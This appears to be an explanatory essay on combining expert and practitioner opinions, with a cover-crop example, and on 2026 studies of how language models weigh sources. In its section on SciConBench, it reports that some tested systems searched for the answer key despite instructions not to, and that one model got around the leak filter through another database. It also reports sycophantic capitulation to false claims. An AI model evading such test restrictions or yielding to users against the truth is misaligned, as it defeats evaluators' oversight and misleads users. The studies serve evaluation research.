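No rule can have both the linear and logarithmic properties in the table unless it follows one source and ignores the rest. Some statisticians think this matters little, because a pooled figure isn't any one person's belief and so needn't behave like one. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) attributes this objection to Lindley and to Genest and Zidek. Another option, which the survey *opinion pooling* covers, is to keep a range by using imprecise probabilities. For the grower, the range could run from 0.30 to 0.80, which is honest but doesn't help her much.

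With equal weights or an even prior, the three rules differ by only 0.08. The assistant can make a much larger mistake when it counts the growers.

### When sources share their information

All these calculations treat the growers as one source. If the assistant instead treats them as twelve independent sources, each saying 0.30, Bayesian updating from an even prior gives:

combined odds = 4 × (3/7)¹² ≈ 0.00015

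The probability is also about 0.00015, so the assistant would be almost certain that the cover crop won't raise the yield, although no grower puts the chance of that above 70%. According to the meeting notes, nine of the growers were relying on the same wet spring, so the calculation counts one bad season up to nine times. As *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) points out, Bayesian methods have to account fully for how opinions depend on one another.

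Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people from one village, whose answers tend to be alike. They use this formula:

effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to be from the truth. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n. If the errors are correlated, the variance falls less, as though there were fewer estimates.

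With a correlation of 0.8, the twelve growers count as 12 ÷ 9.8, or about 1.2 sources. The assistant therefore raises their odds to the power of 1.2 instead of 12, and the answer is 0.59. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation | Effective number of growers | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.00015 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.59 |
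| 1 | 1 | 0.63 |

Applying the formula to odds in this way is an approximation. It would be exact if the growers' evidence followed bell curves with the same spread and the same correlation between every pair, whether or not the cover crop works, but real testimony is less regular. The correlation of 0.8 is also a guess based on how much the growers' stories overlap, since nobody has measured it in the valley.

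Extra sources add little when the correlation is high. At 0.8, even a thousand growers would count as fewer than 1.25 independent sources. Experts' estimates can be correlated too. If three agronomists each say 0.80 after reading the same trials, counting them separately against the growers' single 0.30 would raise the answer from 0.63 to 0.96. Similarly, an assistant that finds ten web pages repeating one press release should count them as one source.

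Where it can, the assistant should trace each opinion to its source before combining them with a formula. Dietrich and List note that when only some members of a group share a piece of information, neither logarithmic nor simple Bayesian pooling is correct, and a more complicated rule is needed. This applies to the growers, since nine of them are drawing on the same bad spring and one has his own six-year record.

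### Where the weights come from

The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 were invented, and an assistant that invents weights can get almost any answer between 0.30 and 0.80. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, a method for basing weights on people's performance. Each person answers calibration questions, which are questions from the field that the researchers know the answers to or will soon learn. These questions test whether people's stated confidence matches how often they are right.

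For each question, a person gives three values: a low one that the truth should fall below only 5% of the time, a middle one that it should fall below half the time, and a high one that it should exceed only 5% of the time. The method then scores two things:

- Statistical accuracy measures how well the true answers fit those percentages, on a scale from 0 to 1. With seven questions, a well-calibrated person would have three or more true answers outside the low-to-high range less than 3% of the time, so someone who does has probably been overconfident.
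- Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are. Someone who says that a yield will change by between −90% and +90% will rarely be wrong but has said very little.

A person's weight is proportional to their accuracy score multiplied by their informativeness score, and the method can give zero weight to anyone whose accuracy score is below a chosen level. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) explain in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* that accuracy scores are designed to vary far more than informativeness scores, so that people can't make up for being wrong by giving narrow ranges. The method then takes a weighted average of everyone's distributions, which is called linear pooling.

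The method works for practitioners too. *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies* (Sparks, Aspinall and colleagues, 2021) used it to estimate how many close contacts children and adults had at school, because there were few measurements for young children. The estimates came from staff at English primary schools, which partly reopened on 1 June 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most were head teachers, deputy heads or other senior staff with classroom experience.

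Twenty-seven people answered all seven calibration questions, and three of them earned about 62% of the group's total score. The most accurate individuals scored 0.18 for statistical accuracy, while the weighted combination of all 27 scored 0.53. That comparison favors the combination, because the researchers tested it on the same questions they had used to set the weights. They also compared the school staff with 27 medical experts who had answered different questions about childhood diseases. Fewer of the staff had extremely low accuracy scores, but their ranges were generally wider.

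Before the schools reopened, the staff also forecast attendance. Their combined middle estimate was that 34.5% of eligible pupils would return on 1 June, and the national figure was 34.4%. The close match was partly luck, since the combined range ran from 3.3% to 63.5%. Some staff had also surveyed parents beforehand. The staff's forecast for teachers was less accurate, at 50.2% against a national figure of 40.0%.

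Earned weights face a harder test on questions that weren't used to set them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts, using 80% of each study's calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Earned weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, since their average accuracy was somewhat lower than that of equal weights (0.43 against 0.54).

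In the same data, the weights accounted for only part of the improvement. Averaging the experts' middle estimates produced errors typically 1.46 times as large as those from combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from combining them with earned weights. Switching from equal to earned weights therefore cut the typical error by only about 11%, which was less than the gain from asking experts how unsure they were and using their answers.

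Bolger and Rowe object that ten test questions are too few to distinguish skill from luck, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences were just luck by shuffling answers at random among the members of each panel. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is good evidence that experts differ in skill, but it doesn't show that ten questions will reliably identify the best experts in a particular panel. The questions can also overlap, so that one lucky guess counts several times. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026)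 proposes a correction.

The advantage was smaller when researchers had to simplify the procedure. In the study by Aspinall and colleagues for the World Health Organization, 72 experts worked remotely, without group meetings, to estimate how people catch diseases from food. Only four reached the usual threshold for statistical accuracy. Earned weights still beat equal ones in 69% of 112 panels, compared with 97% in an earlier set of studies. However, the panels shared many members, and both figures come from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. Cooke co-wrote both this study and the review of 49, so tests by researchers with no stake in the method would be more persuasive.

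Developers can also weight language models this way. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), majority voting and equal averaging worked well when all the models were strong but did worse when some were unreliable. Cooke's weights helped most in the second case, because the test questions showed which models were unreliable. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default for a carefully chosen panel, but they are risky for unvetted web search results.

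To use the method in the valley, someone would have to ask the agronomists and growers about yields on plots that neither had seen, such as the percentage change in maize after rye at a particular research farm. Questions about when fields dry out would test a different skill. An assistant answering one grower can rarely arrange such a test, so it has to judge the weights from the quality of the evidence, and it should check how much they change the answer. Here, moving from equal weights to 0.7 and 0.3 raises the linear answer from 0.55 to 0.65.

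### Merging reasons as well as verdicts

The grower will probably want reasons along with the number. Pooling reasons creates a new problem, which List and Pettit (2002) call the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. They describe a court with three judges that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two judges think the contract was valid and two think the defendant's conduct was a breach, but only one thinks both. Most of the judges therefore reject liability, even though each reason for it has majority support.

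The same thing can happen with three advisers in the valley. Suppose all three agree that rye will raise the yield only if two things are true: the grower can clear it in time, and rye cleared in time helps maize.

| Adviser | Can she clear the rye in time? | Does rye cleared in time help maize? | Will rye raise her yield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agronomist | No | Yes | No |
| First neighbour | Yes | No | No |
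| Second neighbour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each adviser's are consistent. Majorities can even accept every premise for a conclusion that everyone rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each of three claims has majority support: the danger is serious, the equipment would work, and the employees could bear the loss of pay. Yet every employee rejects the sacrifice, because each doubts a different claim.

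Better wording can't prevent these contradictions. List and Pettit prove that they can arise under any voting rule that accepts every consistent set of individual views, treats everyone alike, and settles each question in the same way, using only the answers to that question. Any group that wants a consistent position must sometimes overrule the majority on a question.

An assistant that summarises each reason and each verdict separately can therefore contradict itself: "Most advisers think you can clear the rye in time, and most think it helps if you do, but most expect no gain." It would be worse to hide the contradiction by dropping the last clause and concluding that rye will probably help, because that would attribute one adviser's view to the group. The assistant can avoid both mistakes by reporting each adviser's reasons with their verdict: "Two of the three expect no gain, but for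 different reasons. One doubts that you can clear the rye in time, and the other doubts that it helps even if you do."

If the assistant needs a single answer, it can settle the reasons first and work out the verdict from them. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two*, develop this approach by pooling the probabilities of the basic claims first, then using the results to constrain the probabilities of the claims that depend on them.

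This also gives the assistant a safe way to trust different people on different points. In ordinary linear pooling, a source must have the same weight for every outcome, or the probabilities may not add up to 1. With separate questions about timing and yield, the assistant can weight the growers more heavily on timing and the agronomists more heavily on yield. Suppose the two groups' figures break down like this:

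| | Clears the rye in time | Yield rises if she does | Yield rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agronomists | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Growers | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Weight for the agronomists | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Pooled | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The combined chance of a higher yield is 0.62 × 0.80, or about 0.50, compared with 0.55 from averaging the two verdicts. The lower figure is better supported if the growers know more about timing. Keeping the two factors separate also shows the grower which doubt she can reduce, since hiring a second tractor for a week in April might raise the 0.62. But the assistant can only combine the estimates this way if it knows why each group holds its view, and when that knowledge is tacit, it may have only the verdict.

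### Pooling the evidence behind the opinions

The assistant can also collect the evidence each side has seen and judge it afresh. This should work better than merging their conclusions, which leave out most of what led to them. But *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) uses a mathematical model of jurors who deliberate to show that pooling only part of the evidence can be worse than counting votes.

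In the model, a jury chooses between two options, and the better option has more pieces of evidence on its side. Each juror sees a random selection of the evidence and votes for whichever option it favours. Jurors who disagree with the majority then reveal all the evidence they have for their own side. Everyone adds it to what they know and votes again. The process stops when nobody disagrees or the dissenters have nothing new to reveal.

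Suppose there are 100 pieces of evidence, 60 for the better option and 40 for the worse one. In a very large group, the result depends on how much each juror has seen at the start:

| Pieces each juror has seen | First vote | After one round | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 51 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 71 | Right | Right | Right |

The first vote is right in every row because the evidence favors the better option and chance errors cancel out in a large group. The dissenters then reveal all 40 pieces of evidence for the worse option. A juror who has seen only 39 pieces can't have more than 39 for the better option, so everyone switches to the worse one. Since nobody disagrees any longer, the discussion ends before those who first voted for the better option reveal anything.

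Jurors who have seen 51 pieces of evidence do better, because a few of them hold more than 40 for the better option. Those few keep their view, become the dissenters, and reveal all 60 pieces in the next round. A small group might not include any such jurors. Bauer and Haret admit that the range in which discussion ends badly may be the more realistic one, because people would otherwise have to see a great deal of evidence before forming an opinion.

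They also found that discussion can go better when evidence for the better option is slightly harder to find. Its supporters then start in the minority and speak first, and their evidence usually decides the outcome. The model leaves out a lot. Its jurors never lie or reject evidence, and they give every piece equal weight, so a careful trial counts no more than a rumour.

An assistant could still make the mistake that the model illustrates. If it reads the agronomists' conclusion and then searches for objections, it may find a dozen vivid accounts of failed maize and never look at the trial results behind the conclusion. It would then be like the jurors after one round. The assistant should gather evidence on both sides before it reaches a view, rather than stop searching because the sources it has read so far agree or because it has found one strong set of objections.

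For the grower, the assistant could start with the trials, which give odds of 4 to 1 that a cover crop will raise her yield, and add the local records one at a time. The most useful record is the split field, where the covered half yielded less in five years out of six. Suppose the assistant judges, after allowing for differences between that field and hers, that such a record is three times as likely if a cover crop won't raise her yield as if it will. The odds fall to 4 ÷ 3, and the probability to 0.57. The bad spring then counts once, as a single wet season, however many growers talk about it, and lowers the probability a little more.

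The factor of three is a judgment, and a factor of six would give 0.40. But unlike a weight of 0.3 for "growers", the grower can check it by asking her neighbour what he sowed, when he cleared it and how his soil compares with hers. If the fields are very different, the assistant can disregard his record. The grower will still have to decide whether the final figure justifies buying seed, which depends on what the seed costs and what she stands to gain.

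## How current models treat expert and lay sources

Current language models often respond to the kind of institution behind a claim and to how many times the claim appears, rather than to what the source observed, how often and with what feedback. Several studies from 2026 test for this by changing the speaker and keeping the claim the same, which the CONFLICTS benchmark does not do.

### Ranking by type of institution

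Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. To isolate the effect of the source, they used fictional people, buildings, companies and events that no model could have learned about. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts by changing one detail at a time, such as a birth date or a headquarters, to an equally plausible alternative.

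Each model saw both versions as tables and had to choose between them. In one condition the tables named no source. In the other, each table came from an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual. The researchers measured how far the names moved the model's answer:

preference = probability of an answer with sources named − probability of the same answer without them

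Suppose one table gives a person's birth year as 1961 and another gives 1964. When neither table names a source, a model assigns 1961 a probability of 0.50. If the probability rises to 0.70 when the first table cites a civil registry and the second cites a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points.

The models' rankings were largely the same, with government first, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Academic titles, a sign of personal training, had only a weak effect, much smaller than that of the type of organisation.

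Developers can't reliably discover such rankings by asking the models. When the researchers asked which source was more credible, the model's answer significantly contradicted its behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

Most models also rarely declined to answer. When neither table named a source, the prompt didn't contain enough information to settle the question, so the right reply was "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 4%, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than 50%.

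A test on invented facts can't show whether the ranking is a mistake. A civil registry has good reason to know a birth date, so a sensible person would prefer it. None of the invented individuals had watched a field flood or lived with an illness, and the invented agencies had no record of errors. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Relevant knowledge can overturn the usual ranking, and this experiment doesn't test whether a model's ranking would change in such cases.

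Kumar and Chopra's *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing a fault, because it used real trivia questions that the models had already answered correctly. When one added sentence attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source", seven of the eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, changed between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. The sentence contained no evidence, and anyone can call a source "verified" on a web page. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, so the weakness is not inevitable.

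In most of the models, the verified source had more influence than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer, though the comparison is slightly uneven because the user was only "pretty sure". Kumar and Chopra also looked inside three of the models for the patterns of activity that went with each kind of endorsement. Removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user pattern cut it by at most 11. Training a model to stop flattering its users may therefore do little to reduce its deference to official-looking pages.

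### Being swayed by volume

Repetition reversed the ranking that Schuster and colleagues had found. They set one table from a government agency against a rival claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference | Which claim the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points | Social media |
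| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

The models got this nearly backwards because they responded mainly to repeated text. Adding a second independent witness made little difference when both names appeared above one table, but repeating one person's claim shifted the models' answers almost as much as adding a second person did.

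Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, on the small Gemma 3 4B. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher. The copy in training saw some claims twice, and it learned to give the probabilities that the teacher gave when each claim appeared once:

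penalty = 0.2 × difference from the teacher without repetition + 0.8 × difference from the teacher with repetition

Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest cut, from 45.9 points to 9.6, came from tests that set a government source against a repeated claim with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so its effect extended to kinds of source it had not included.

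This repair makes a model stick to its ranking, whether or not the ranking is sound. After training, the model favoured government sources over social media by 9.1 points, up from 3.4. It also treated two tables from different users more like one table naming both users, so it might discount independent witnesses as well as copies. The researchers don't know whether the method works on ordinary web pages, where the same story appears in many wordings.

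Suppose the grower's assistant finds an agricultural agency's page about the trials, six forum posts retelling the bad spring, and one post by the farmer with the split field. A model that ranks sources by institution will follow the agency, even if its trials ran on drier land, while one that responds to volume will follow the story of the bad spring. These faults favor different sources, but they won't necessarily cancel out, and the result may depend on how many copies of the story the search returned. Either fault gives too little weight to the farmer with the split field, who has the best local evidence about yield, because he is an individual and posted only once.

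The assistant should already trace each post to whoever made the observation before pooling, and this would deal with the repetition. It could deal with the ranking by replacing each publisher's name with a note on how the source got its information.

### Reporting the research accurately

Deferring to research helps the grower only if the model reports the research correctly. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SciConBench, a set of questions from Cochrane's systematic reviews. Each review gathers and appraises the studies on one health question and ends with the reviewers' conclusions. The set had about 9,110 questions at its release in June 2026, and monthly updates raised that to 9,214 by October.

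The main test used 268 reviews published after the training data of all eight systems ended. Each system searched the web and wrote a paragraph answering the question. The reviews were also online, and in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, Jung describes systems that searched for the Cochrane review despite instructions not to. The researchers therefore filtered out Cochrane pages, anything with the review's title, and search results newer than the review. DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested later, got around the filter by recalling a review's identifier and fetching the text from another database, so the researchers blocked that route too.

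To score an answer, a language model split it into single facts and compared them with the review:

accuracy = share of facts the review supports × (1 − share it contradicts)

coverage = share of the reviewers' own facts that the answer includes

score = 2 × accuracy × coverage ÷ (accuracy + coverage)

For example, if a review supports 10 of an answer's 20 facts and contradicts 2, accuracy is 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. If the answer includes 4 of the reviewers' 10 facts, coverage is 0.40, and the score is 0.42.

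| System | Score with the review available | Score with leaks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research (OpenAI) | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research (OpenAI) | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Sonar Deep Research (Perplexity) | 0.351 | 0.237 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.213 | 0.194 |
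| DR Tulu (Ai2) | 0.175 | 0.145 |

Newer models have improved on this, though unevenly. In the September 2026 round, on 185 more recent reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 with leaks blocked, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 0.324, Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.312 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 0.299.

These scores are low partly because the test is strict. A true statement that the review doesn't mention lowers the accuracy score, and two doctors who labelled a sample of facts for accuracy agreed on only 69% of them. But the reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers, so the scoring method doesn't explain most of the gap.

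Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to three consumer tools with nothing blocked, so the tools could have read the review itself. At least one fact contradicted the review in 56.3% of answers from Google AI Overview, 59.0% from Google AI Mode and 50.8% from OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians. These figures make the answers sound worse than they were, because a long answer has many chances to include an error. Of all the individual facts in OpenEvidence's answers, 3.0% contradicted the review. However, some of the wrong facts reversed the effect of a treatment, and even one such error can matter a great deal.

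The errors came mostly from misinterpreting evidence rather than failing to find it. Jung and colleagues read 20 records of models at work and found that models had misinterpreted evidence in 18. Models presented treatments as effective when the evidence was "very uncertain", and some reported effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. One answer from Gemini 3 Pro cited "high-quality evidence" that a diet prevents heart disease, although the Cochrane review rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low.

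Models also overgeneralise when they summarise a single study. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It looked for three changes: dropping a limit on who the finding applies to, moving from the past tense to the present, and turning a result into a recommendation. The odds of such an overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in human experts' summaries of the same articles.

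Asking models to be accurate often increased the number of summaries that made broad claims. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim. With a plain request, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one, and this rose to 80 when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Some of these broader claims may be justified, since the researchers checked them against the wording of the text and not against the evidence. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better or worse.

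This kind of stretching can make the grower see a disagreement that doesn't exist. In a trial at 11 sites with drained soil, maize might yield more after rye. If a summary of the trial reads "cover crops raise maize yields", her neighbours on wet ground seem to contradict the science, although the trial included no land like theirs.

### When the user is the practitioner

The grower may also argue with the assistant from her own experience. Findings differ on how much her credentials would affect sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user at the expense of the truth.

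Two studies found that a user's stated expertise hardly matters. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and that describing the user as a beginner or as advanced changed this by at most 4.4%. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, with 21 wordings of the user's opinion. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.02 when the user claimed expertise, claimed it in another field or denied having it.

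Other wordings had much larger effects. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" and X was wrong, average accuracy fell by 0.29, to 0.28. Part of that fall may have occurred because a model could read the question as asking what the group believes. But the user's confidence also mattered. Users who said they were unsure had the least influence, even though confidence is no reason to trust a practitioner's judgment.

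In medicine, a source's specific professional title does affect models' answers. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models the same wrong hint, attributed to people at four stages of medical training, and accuracy fell further with each step up in rank. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models. In each trial, a user made a false medical claim either in the first question or after the model had answered correctly. The table gives the share of replies that accepted the false claim.

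| Claimed role | Claim in the first question | Claim after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Nurse | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Medical student | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| Physician | 2.9% | 9.0% |

On average, models gave in more often to a medical student than to a nurse, who usually has far more experience with patients. Two of the five models account for most of that difference, so it isn't a general pattern. "Board-certified physician" may have an effect that "expert in this area" lacks because it is more specific, or because medical questions differ from trivia. None of these four studies tested a user who, like the grower's neighbours, claimed thirty years of practice but no qualification.

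Invented references in a first question made models more likely to accept a false claim. When the references were used to challenge a correct answer, models became less likely to give in, with the rate falling from 8.7% with no reference to 5.7% with several. The models' written reasoning suggests this happened because they examined references more closely after they had already answered.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) measured separately what models do with a claim when a user challenges it and how they treat the user. They challenged 14 models in 2,310 scripted scenarios across subjects such as health, law and history, and collected 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in fewer than 2%. They validated the user in 85% of replies, for example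 by agreeing or apologising, and openly pushed back in only 2%. When they explicitly apologised, they still kept the claim in 59% of replies.

Models differed widely. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and the much smaller DeepSeek 7B in 40%. Models kept their advice more often than usual, by 9.4 percentage points, when a user called it baseless, and less often, by 6.7 points, when a user said the model wasn't qualified to give it, though neither challenge added information about the problem. In health advice, 57% of replies handed authority to someone else, often by recommending a doctor. That may be sensible for a symptom, but it doesn't help a patient who asks why her experience differs from her doctor's advice.

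The scripted users never gave a reason, and about 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct, so the models were usually right to keep those answers. A practitioner needs a model that changes its answer when given a good reason, and the study can't show whether models do this. The grower might reply, "That won't work here. My field stays under water until May." If the trials ran on drained soil, the assistant should lower its estimate. If it answers "You're absolutely right, I apologise" and still puts the chance at 80%, she may think it has accounted for the flooding. She should ignore the apology and check whether the estimate changed.

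## Giving a verdict or setting out the disagreement

After weighing the agronomists' views against those of other growers, the assistant can tell the grower what to do, or explain how the two groups disagree and let her choose. Which is better depends largely on what she stands to gain or lose, so two growers with the same evidence may need different replies.

### The best case for each side

For either reply, the assistant needs the strongest accurate version of both positions. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should hear arguments from those who believe them, because opponents rarely present them at full strength. "Some local growers are sceptical" understates the growers' position because it reports their attitude without their evidence. The growers' best evidence is the six-year record from the split field, and the agronomists' is their side-by-side plots.

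*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a useful standard for such summaries. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wants it to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. The twelve growers should likewise be able to read the assistant's account of their position and agree that it is accurate.

This standard also rules out improving a position too much. The assistant might know that decaying rye can tie up nitrogen that young maize needs. That is a good argument against rye, but if none of the grower's neighbours made it, the assistant should present it as its own point. Otherwise she will think they have a reason they never gave.

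Tacit knowledge is harder to present well, because the person who has it may have no argument to offer. The best support for their view is then their record of being right.

The best case for a view can be short. An assistant can explain in a sentence or two why facilitators believed in facilitated communication, then report the controlled tests that contradicted that belief.

### Reasons to give a verdict

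The grower has to buy seed by autumn or go without. If the reply leaves her undecided, she will probably leave the ground bare by default. If the assistant only lists considerations, she has to weigh them again herself, with less time and fewer sources than the assistant had.

Vagueness can also be a way of avoiding blame. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate people, and treats it as a breach of honesty. By that standard, an assistant that has arrived at an estimate of 0.65 and replies "It depends on many factors" is hiding its estimate. "It depends" is useful only if the assistant also says which factors matter and how each would change the answer.

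The argument for a verdict is weaker when the assistant doesn't know what the user values. The Japanese patients who chose between strokes and bleeds weighed them very differently than their physicians did. A verdict on the drug would have depended on how someone weighed strokes against bleeds, and a patient might not have noticed that the weighting wasn't her own.

### Reasons to show the disagreement

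A merged figure hides information that the grower could use. The assistant would report 0.55 whether both groups said 0.55 or one said 0.80 and the other 0.30. In the first case, asking the two groups again would probably tell her little. In the second, at least one group has probably missed something, and talking to the neighbour who split his field might reveal what.

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, argues more broadly in *Keep it complex* (2010) that governments push experts towards a single definitive recommendation even when the evidence supports several. He prefers "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out the reasonable interpretations and the assumptions behind each. For the grower, that could mean "Sow if you think your ground behaves like the trial plots, and don't if you think it behaves like your neighbour's."

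The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore defend published dissent in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010). They argue that a group's authority comes from how well it deliberated, and that unanimity is a poor sign of this. If the public trusts only unanimous experts, the experts have a reason to hide their disagreements. A group that reports a serious minority gives outsiders some evidence that it heard the objections. The minority can accept the majority's conclusion as the group's position while saying that it disagrees. Similarly, the Bank of England sets a single interest rate but publishes how each member of its Monetary Policy Committee voted.

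This supports giving a verdict and reporting the dissent, but it doesn't mean the assistant should report every dissent. Beatty and Moore mean a minority that the group can't reasonably dismiss, and people can manufacture dissent, as tobacco companies did when they paid for research and publicity that made the harms of smoking look unsettled. The agronomists and growers also haven't deliberated together, so their disagreement isn't evidence that anyone has tested the objections.

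Another reason to show disagreement is that many people use the same assistant. Askell and colleagues worry that Claude could make opinion more uniform by nudging many people towards its own views. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this concern is realistic. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey. The survey followed immediately, so the effect may not last.

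Shared advice also leads to shared mistakes. Suppose 1,000 growers decide for themselves and each has a 30% chance of choosing wrongly. About 300 will make a mistake. If they all follow one assistant whose advice has a 20% chance of being wrong for the whole valley, the average falls to 200, but there is now a one-in-five chance that all 1,000 are wrong in the same year. If the advice is to sow rye, there will also be no bare fields left for comparison. These figures are invented. A grower who cares only about her own field should still prefer the 20% risk, but the valley as a whole loses variety and a way to learn.

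### Deferring to established experts

A third view is that the assistant should simply pass on what established experts say, because it may misjudge when it knows better. Suppose that the experts are right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the assistant, working alone, on 85%. If their errors are independent, there are two ways for them to disagree:

experts right, assistant wrong: 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135

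assistant right, experts wrong: 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085

The experts are therefore right in 0.135 ÷ 0.220, or 61%, of the disagreements. An assistant that overrules them every time will be wrong in most of those disagreements, even though it is right on most questions. If its own accuracy were 95%, it would be right in 68% of the disagreements, and overruling the experts would be the better policy.

The assistant has to judge which of these situations it is in, and its confidence is a poor guide. Some of its errors come from misreading research, as Jung and colleagues found in models' summaries of medical evidence. Its errors also aren't independent of the experts' errors, because it learned much of what it knows from experts.

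The calculation also treats all disagreements alike. An assistant that can name a fact the experts overlooked has a much stronger case than one that merely reaches a different answer. In Cumbria, the scientists had studied clay and overlooked that the hills were peat. In the wet valley, the overlooked fact might be that the trials had no sites that stay under water in spring.

A similar debate in medicine concerns what doctors should do when they disagree with an AI system. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe three common answers: the doctor should defer to the system, overrule it, or get a second opinion from another doctor. They test them on an invented patient, aged 75, with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, the experienced doctor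 would hold off and monitor the patient closely, and clinical guidelines don't settle the matter.

The system can compare the patient with many similar ones, but it may have no way to record what the patient has told the doctor about earlier trouble with blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no single rule about which side to follow will work, because either side may be wrong or both may be partly right. They would first ask what kind of disagreement it is. They also point out that responsibility isn't shared equally, since the doctor has to explain the decision to the patient.

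A sensible default for an assistant is to start from the established experts' position and depart from it only for a specific reason that the user can check. It should then report both the position and the reason: "The agency recommends rye. I'm less sure for your field, because all its trials were on land that drains by March." If the assistant is wrong about the trials, the user can find out and go back to the agency's advice.

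### What developers ask for

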